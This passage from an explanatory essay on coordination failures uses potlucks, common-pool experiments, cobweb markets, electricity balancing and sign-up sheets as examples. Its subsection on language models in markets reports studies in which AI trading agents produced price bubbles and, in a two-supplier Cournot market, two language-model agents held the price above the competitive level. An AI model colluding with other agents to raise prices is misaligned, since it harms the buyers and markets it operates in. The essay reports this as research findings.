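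The evidence that this happened in the experiments is suggestive but not strong. Saijo and colleagues reanalyzed the original data and found that high totals tended to precede low ones in all six groups in the second half of the sessions, compared with three of the six in the first half. However, in such short series, even independent choices tend to show a slight pattern of this kind. The ten-token groups also earned far more than the full cycle would have given them. Players seem to have responded to several past rounds at once, and with some error, which would have softened the swings. According to EconPort, the variation in returns shrank over time but never settled. This is compatible with the reanalysis, which measured how regularly each group's totals alternated, not whether the swings grew.

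### Remedies

In a pure coordination failure, guests need information or assigned contributions, and they have no reason to break an agreement about who brings what. In the free-riding potluck, such an agreement is not enough. If the ten guests agree to bring 11.75 portions each, for the ideal total of 117.5, each would still rather bring less, because the last portion costs a guest 2 but reduces that guest's own expected harm by only 0.20.

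Splitting the food bill equally would solve this. Each guest would then bear a tenth of the cost as well as a tenth of the harm, and would want what is best for the group. In the credit-seeking potluck, splitting the bill would raise supply to 18 times demand, because guests would keep all the credit for their own dishes while paying only a tenth of the cost. A charge of 0.80 per portion would work there, because it would bring equilibrium supply down to exactly 100. Whether a market price can provide the right incentives is a separate question.

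A charge corrects players' incentives but does not stop them from over-correcting. In the common-pool game, a charge of about 7.9 cents per token would move the equilibrium from 64 tokens to the ideal 36. But players would still cut back by half a token for each extra token the others put in, so the equilibrium would be as unstable as before.

A cap can solve both problems. If no player could put in more than five tokens, everyone would want to put in five, whatever they expected from the others. The total would be 40 tokens every round, and the group would gain 99 percent of the maximum. Saijo and colleagues recommend caps for this reason. They also suggest letting only one or a few users change their behavior at a time, which resembles the token scheme that Radziszewska and colleagues proposed for electricity suppliers. A cap is less useful at a potluck where demand varies, because someone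 has to change it whenever appetites change.

*Comparing regulations to protect the commons* (Ambec, Garapin and colleagues, 2009) compared three regulations in the laboratory: an access fee combined with a subsidy, tradable quotas, and non-tradable quotas. All three reduced use by about the same amount, but use varied more under the fee. One possible reason is that a fee leaves users uncertain about what others will do. Theory had predicted that all three regulations would make every user better off, but none did. The fee was better than tradable quotas at selecting the most efficient users.

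Norms can work too, even when selfish people would in theory ignore them. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) let some players talk, some pay to fine one another, and some talk once and then fine one another. Ostrom's later summary includes groups that could design their own system of fines. The table shows results for players with 25 tokens.

| What players could do | Share of maximum gained | Broken agreements |
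|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3% | n/a |
| Fine one another | 39% (no gain after the cost of fines) | n/a |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% (69% after the cost of fines) | not given |
| Design their own fines: four groups that agreed on a system | 93% | 4% |
| Design their own fines: two groups that did not | 56% | 42% |

With ten tokens each, groups that talked before every round gained close to 100 percent of the maximum. Players saw only the group's total, so they could not identify anyone who broke an agreement, but complaining that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to restore cooperation. Fines alone were less effective, partly because some fined players retaliated against those they suspected of fining them. The last two rows are weaker evidence for self-made rules than they look, because groups that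 could agree on a system may have been more cooperative to begin with.

These results also show that talking can solve problems that aren't coordination failures. Coordinating on the equilibrium would have given the groups only 40 percent of the maximum. They did better because people kept their promises even though they would have gained more by breaking them.

### Cases that mix both

Most real cases probably involve both failures, as the credit-seeking potluck does. Its equilibrium supply is 180 portions, which is 80 too many. If the ten guests instead bring 190 in total one week, and each then makes the best reply to what the others brought the week before, supply falls to about 139 and then jumps to 330.

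But the test can still show how much each failure contributes. In the common-pool game, perfect forecasts would lead to the equilibrium, which loses about 60 percent of the maximum gain because of incentives. The ten-token groups lost only two or three percentage points more, whereas the 25-token groups lost another 43. Better forecasting would therefore have done almost nothing for the ten-token groups but might have helped the 25-token groups a lot.

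Poor coordination may not explain all of the remainder. Totals in the 25-token groups ranged from 42 to 115, which suggests that players put in too much on average as well as varying from round to round. Saijo and colleagues estimate that players disliked seeing others earn more, especially early on, and such spite would raise investment above the equilibrium.

The loss cannot always be divided into a part caused by incentives and a part caused by uncertainty. In the free-riding potluck with ten guests, a perfect forecast of demand removes both the incentive problem and the uncertainty, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the loss.

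The test also needs adjusting for games with more than one equilibrium. If nobody brings food because everyone correctly expects the others to bring none, better forecasts will not help, even if everyone would gladly cook in a different equilibrium. It makes more sense to call this a coordination failure, and to blame incentives only when every equilibrium is bad for the group.

Players in a commons can also fail to settle on a good equilibrium. *Rent Dissipation and Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources* reports experiments in which heavy use could permanently destroy the resource. When even equilibrium play carried a substantial risk of destruction, groups always destroyed the resource, usually quickly. One version also had a second, completely safe equilibrium that gave players nearly the maximum gain, but groups did not settle there. The safe equilibrium was worth keeping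 without a charge, but players needed enough assurance that the others would show restraint.

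## Would a market price bring supply into line with demand?

In a market, a shortage raises the price. The higher price leads suppliers to produce more and some buyers to buy less, which closes the gap. An excess lowers the price and has the opposite effects. Cooks also earn money for every portion they sell, so they are less tempted to free-ride on other people's cooking.

The potluck has no price, and nobody can change the amount of food once the guests arrive. Adding a price without changing the timing helps less than this suggests, because cooks who have to make the food before the market opens must forecast the price, which depends on how much all the other cooks have made. If people order first and cooks then make what they ordered, nobody has to forecast anything.

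### When the price forms after production

Suppose cooks decide on Monday how much to make for a Friday market, and unsold food spoils on Friday night. They plan for the price they expect, pᵉ, while buyers respond to the actual price, p:

supply = s × pᵉ

demand = a − b × p

On Friday, the price settles at whatever level makes buyers take everything on the tables. Let p* be the price at which the cooks' plans and the buyers' wishes agree. Setting supply equal to demand gives

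p − p* = −(s/b) × (pᵉ − p*)

If cooks expect a price that is too high, they make too much and the actual price is too low. Economists call this the cobweb model, after the pattern that successive prices trace on a supply and demand diagram. Mordecai Ezekiel analyzed it in 1938 for suppliers who use the naive forecast, which here is last week's price. Each deviation from p* is then −s/b times the one before, so the swings die out only if buyers respond to the price more strongly than cooks do.

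The table shows invented figures with s = 30, b = 20 and a = 250, so s/b is 1.5. The market would balance at 150 portions and a price of $5, but the cooks start by expecting $6. In the last two columns, they move their forecast only halfway toward the latest price.

| Week | Supply, naive | Price, naive | Supply, halfway | Price, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | $3.50 | 180 | $3.50 |
| 2 | 105 | $7.25 | 142.5 | $5.38 |
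| 3 | 217.5 | $1.63 | 151.9 | $4.91 |
| 4 | 48.8 | $10.06 | 149.5 | $5.02 |

Supply equals demand every week, even in the naive columns. Nobody throws food away, and nobody willing to pay Friday's price goes without, so by definition there is no excess or starvation. But in week 3 the cooks sell portions for $1.63 that cost up to $7.25 to make, and in week 4 someone willing to pay $9 gets nothing because the price is higher. That person no longer counts as unmet demand, and neither does a hungry person with no money.

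If the supply curve reflects the cost of each extra portion and the demand curve reflects its value to buyers, a miss of Δ portions costs the group

(Δ²/2) × (1/s + 1/b)

This loss is $37.50 in week 1, or 4 percent of the most the market could gain, and $427 in week 4, or 46 percent. If the cooks had thrown away the 30 surplus portions in week 1 instead of cutting the price, the loss would have been $165. So a price greatly reduces the loss from a miss of a given size, but it does not stop the misses from growing.

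A market price helps least when buyers hardly respond to it, meaning b is small. The ratio s/b is then large, which makes the naive rule less stable and the price swings larger. At the potluck, appetites are fixed, so b is zero and no price could clear a shortage once the food is on the table.

### Better price forecasts

The rule in the last two columns is an adaptive forecast, which Marc Nerlove studied in 1958. The cooks move their forecast by a fraction w of its last error. The forecast's distance from p* is then multiplied every week by

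1 − w(1 + s/b)

This has the same form as the over-correction model, with w(1 + s/b) in place of the total response K. When s/b is 1.5, the swings die out for any w below 0.8. The naive forecast (w = 1) gives −1.5, so the swings grow, while w = 0.5 gives −0.25, so they die out quickly.

In the market, doubling the number of cooks and the number of buyers doubles both s and b, so their ratio stays the same, whereas K in the potluck rises with the number of guests. Cooks also don't need to know how many others there are. If 100 identical cooks expect a price of $5, each makes 1.5 portions, and each would make the same amount with 200 cooks and twice as many buyers. This is probably the biggest advantage of a price over a record of past totals. But the cooks must still choose w without knowing s/b.

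John Muth argued in 1961 that suppliers should not keep making errors they could predict. Naive cooks' price forecasts are too high one week and too low the next, and anyone who noticed this pattern could profit from it. Muth proposed what economists now call rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts are right on average, given how everyone acts on them. In the cobweb model, only a forecast of p* meets this condition. If everyone expects $5, supply is 150 and the price is $5, apart from random shocks.

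Simple learning can sometimes replace the knowledge of supply and demand curves that Muth's cooks seem to need. If cooks forecast the average of all past prices, they are making an adaptive forecast in which w, the weight on the newest price, shrinks every round. Eventually w falls below any stability limit.

Better forecasts may also cost time or money. In 1997, William Brock and Cars Hommes analyzed suppliers who can switch between a free naive forecast and an accurate one that they have to pay for. If a share x of the cooks use the naive forecast and the rest correctly foresee Friday's price, each deviation from p* is the previous one multiplied by

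−(s/b)x / [1 + (s/b)(1 − x)]

With s/b = 1.5, the swings die out as long as fewer than five sixths of the cooks are naive. When prices are calm, the free forecast is nearly as good as the expensive one, so cooks stop paying. Once too many have stopped, the swings grow until accurate forecasts are worth buying again. Prices can therefore keep fluctuating even though each cook chooses a forecast for a sensible reason.

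### People forecasting prices

*Learning in Cobweb Experiments* (Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2003; published in *Macroeconomic Dynamics* in 2007) tested how people forecast in such markets. Groups of six forecast a price in each of 50 rounds and earned more for smaller errors. A computer turned each forecast into a quantity, supplying the rule for acting on forecasts that the potluck lacks. Participants saw past prices but did not know the market equations or that their forecasts affected the price.

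There were three versions, with six groups in each. Random shocks alone would have given the price a variance of 0.25.

| s/b at the balanced price | Price variance, all 50 rounds | Price variance, last 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.31 to 0.41 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| 1.96 | 0.46 to 0.80 | 0.26 to 0.60 |
| 7.75 | 1.56 to 4.23 | 0.66 to 3.32 |

The average price was close to the balanced price in all three versions, and differed significantly from it in only one of the 18 groups. As with attendance at the bar, fluctuations can be large even when the average is close to balance. In the last row, the variances imply that supply typically varied by about 35 to 60 percent of its average, compared with 7 to 11 percent in the first row.

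People did much better than the naive forecast, which in the most unstable version would have sent the price back and forth across nearly its whole range from 0 to 10. They also mostly avoided regular cycles, which left little pattern for a forecaster to exploit. But in the most unstable version they earned 29,840 points on average. They would have earned 37,950 if everyone had used an adaptive forecast with w = 0.2, and 61,242 if they had known the balanced price exactly. People seem to have removed the predictable part of the swings without finding a forecast that would calm the market.

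In 2009, Peter Heemeijer and co-authors compared this kind of market with one in which high forecasts raise the price, as they can for shares or houses. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, give the two price rules, leaving out a small random shock:

production market: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

asset market: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

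Both markets are in balance at a price of 60. If all six people forecast 70, the price in the production market is 50.5, so everyone is wrong by almost 20 and has a strong reason to change. In the asset market, the same forecasts produce a price of 69.5, so everyone is nearly right and a shared mistake can last a long time.

In the production market, people usually reached the balanced price within ten rounds. In the asset market, prices often kept fluctuating, and people tended to expect recent trends to continue. The potluck resembles the production market because when guests all expect a shortage, they bring more food and the shortage doesn't happen.

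The price rule alone does not explain the fast convergence, since with naive forecasts the production market would have needed 14 rounds to halve an initial deviation. But that market's equivalent of s/b was 20/21, just inside the stable range, so the result agrees with Hommes and colleagues' stable version and doesn't contradict the large swings in the other two.

### Selling what is already made

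Forecasting experiments leave out trading. Mestelman and Welland (1988), in *Advance Production in Experimental Markets*, had sellers choose and pay for their output before trading began. They compared a posted-offer market, in which sellers name prices and buyers accept or refuse, with a double auction, in which both sides make offers. In earlier experiments where sellers produced only what they had sold, the two markets had different average prices and different splits of the gains from trade. With advance production, these differences disappeared, but traders still achieved more of the possible gains in the double auction.

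*Price-Setting and Attainment of Equilibrium* (Collins, James and colleagues, 2017) reports that advance production slowed the convergence of prices and reduced the gains from trade compared with production to order. (Johnson and Plott ran another advance-production experiment in 1989, with different parameters.) Collins and colleagues then tested whether the way prices form affects how well people decide what to produce. Each person in a group of five chose whether to make one unit. During six stretches of eight rounds, demand and costs stayed fixed and the right number of producers was three.

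In some groups, a rule set one price at which every unit sold, as in the cobweb model. In others, the producers learned how many units there were and then posted their own prices. There were eight groups for each format, and so 48 stretches. The table shows in how many stretches the same three people produced in all eight rounds.

| How the experiment presented and set prices | Stretches with the right three producers throughout |
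|---|---|
| Payoff formula, as in earlier market-entry games | 2 of 48 |
| Demand schedule with one automatic price | 5 of 48 |
| Demand schedule with prices posted by producers | 13 of 48 |

Posting prices gave people an extra decision to make, but it helped them settle on who should produce. This may be because it concentrates the loss from overproduction on fewer people. Suppose each unit costs 4 to make and four people produce. In one version of the experiment, the automatic price would then be 2, and each producer would lose 2. If all four post a price of 4 instead, three sell their units and break even, while the fourth sells nothing and loses 4, and so has a much stronger reason to stay out next time.

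But the fourth unit is wasted, which cannot happen with the automatic price. Posted prices seem to have made overproduction less common but allowed food to go unsold again. Requiring every unit to sell at the equilibrium price as well reduces the count from 13 stretches to eight, so even with posted prices, most groups had trouble settling on the right producers.

### Language models in markets

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested language models in Heemeijer's two markets. In the production market, GPT-4 agents reached balance in 10 to 15 rounds, not much slower than people, while GPT-3.5 agents took about 25. GPT-4 did not converge when it could see only its most recent reasoning, even though it always had the full price history. Both models are long out of date, so the experiment is weak evidence about current ones.

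*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models, but in an asset market. When all six agents ran on the same model, three models stayed at or near the fundamental price and five produced bubbles, though one of the five did so only some of the time. The other seven did neither. In a market with six different models, bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs, although only two of the six models produced them when trading with copies of themselves.

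Variety among the agents had a mixed effect on price swings in that market. Gemini 3 Flash forecast the fundamental price exactly when it traded with copies of itself. When placed among five agents that followed trends, it began to anticipate their forecasts, earned more than they did, and made the swings larger. GPT-5 Mini also began following the trend but made the swings smaller. These results don't apply directly to the potluck, because following a trend is profitable only if other people's forecasts move the price in the same direction. In a production market, an agent that foresaw a glut would earn more by producing less, which would reduce the glut.

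Trading agents may also fail to reach the market-clearing price. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, ran double auctions with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, in which the best outcome was six trades at $2. GPT-5.4 agents averaged only about three trades a round because they kept improving their offers by a cent instead of accepting one. GPT-5.4 mini did better, capturing 91 percent of the possible gains by the fifth round, but its prices were still about three times as dispersed as those in the 1962 human experiment used as the benchmark.

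Sellers in these auctions bore a cost only if they traded. If they had already made six portions and behaved the same way, about half of the food in the GPT-5.4 markets would have spoiled. They might well haggle less over food that was about to spoil, but nobody has tested that here.

Suppliers can also learn to keep the price up. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), a language-model agent chose how much to produce in a market with one rival. The agent gradually converged to the Nash equilibrium output when its rival always played it. When both suppliers were language-model agents, the price rose and then settled above the competitive level. Such a market can clear in every round and still supply less than a competitive market would.

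### A bar that sets its own price

In Polenakis and colleagues' version of the El Farol problem, the bar forecasts attendance and announces a price before people decide whether to come. It charges more when it expects a crowd and offers discounts when it expects a quiet night. People go if the evening is worth more to them than the price.

An entry price works well on average in the bar where each of n visitors gains 60 − n and free entry leaves them with almost nothing. A price of 30 would cut attendance from about 60 to about 30, which is the best number for the group. A bar with no costs would choose this price anyway, because its revenue of p(60 − p) is highest at p = 30. But the bar then collects the entire gain of 900, so its visitors are no better off than with free entry unless it returns some of the money.

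Polenakis and colleagues warn that a bar with market power may also charge so much that too few people come. This does not happen in the example because everybody values the evening equally, so the bar can capture the whole gain without deterring any worthwhile visits. When people value the evening differently, a profit-seeking bar usually earns more by setting a higher price that deters some of these visits.

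A price also does not determine which of a group of identical people will go. At a charge of 30, each of 100 people could go with a probability of about 0.3, and attendance would still have a standard deviation of 4.6. If some people value the evening more than others, those who value it most will pay and the rest will stay home. If they all value it equally, the bar needs to sell a fixed number of tickets. Similarly, a small surcharge on the larger server could send all the identical language-model agents that chose it to the smaller one, whereas selling six places on the larger server and two on the smaller would fill both.

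Repeated price changes can create new swings. In an example from Polenakis and colleagues, a discount fills the bar, the crowd discourages people from coming, attendance falls, and the bar offers another discount. They discuss when such a system might settle but give no simulation or proof that it would.

### Electricity

Prices come closest to matching supply with demand when buyers and sellers can make binding agreements before production. In day-ahead electricity markets, for example, generators and retailers agree on quantities for each period of the following day. If everyone then produced and used exactly what they had agreed, supply would equal demand, and nobody would need to guess what the others planned.

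But weather, breakdowns and consumers' habits can alter supply or consumption after trading, and the grid needs the two to match almost continuously. Electricity systems therefore add imbalance charges, which companies pay when they depart from their agreed quantities, and reserves, which are plants or batteries whose output the grid operator can change at short notice. The reserves correct the mismatches that remain after the price has coordinated companies' plans. A potluck could similarly keep some frozen pizzas and have someone ready to heat them if food ran short.

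Radziszewska and colleagues explain that large grids keep a permanent reserve, but small microgrids usually cannot afford one. A microgrid connected to the main grid can draw on that grid instead, so its owners can treat balance as a constraint and concentrate on profit. For an isolated microgrid, they suggest that suppliers share prices and face a cost that rises with the imbalance. The cheapest sources would run first, and the most expensive would be kept for emergencies. They say this leads to "almost perfect balancing", but their simulations did not include prices.

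An imbalance charge also supplies the payoff function that Enumula and Rao left out, since it puts a price on both shortage and excess. If shortage costs more, a supplier does best to promise less than it expects to produce. Suppose a wind farm expects to produce 100 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and a missing unit costs it three times as much as a surplus one. It pays least if it promises about 93 units, and it then falls short a quarter of the time. If 100 farms do this, they will on average deliver about 670 units more than they promised. The charge therefore produces a steady excess over the agreed total even though each farm is planning sensibly.

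Charging each farm for its own error can also overstate the grid's imbalance. If these 100 farms promise their expected output and their errors are independent, each misses by about eight units on average, so together they pay for about 800 units of error. Their combined output misses by only about 80, because most of the errors cancel. A charge could instead depend on whether a farm's error adds to the grid's overall imbalance or reduces it. That would match the incentive more closely to the grid's needs, but if many battery owners responded to the same live charge at once, they could over-correct, like guests reacting to the same shortage.

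### Where there is no price

At many shared events, a price is unavailable or unwelcome. Friends don't usually charge one another for lasagna, and if a host did, guests might stop bringing any. Charging for food at a relief kitchen would balance supply and demand by turning away the people the kitchen is meant to feed. In an emergency, there may be no time to trade.

Some of the benefit comes from agreements made before production, which don't require money. A sign-up sheet lets each guest see how much others have promised and add only what is still missing. It works much like Radziszewska and colleagues' ranking of suppliers, with guests ranked in the order they sign. The sheet can't predict appetites, and it gives people who would rather not cook no reason to do so. But if guests keep their promises and want the amount of food to match demand, they can learn from the sheet what the other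 99 will bring, which they can't learn reliably from any record of past dinners.
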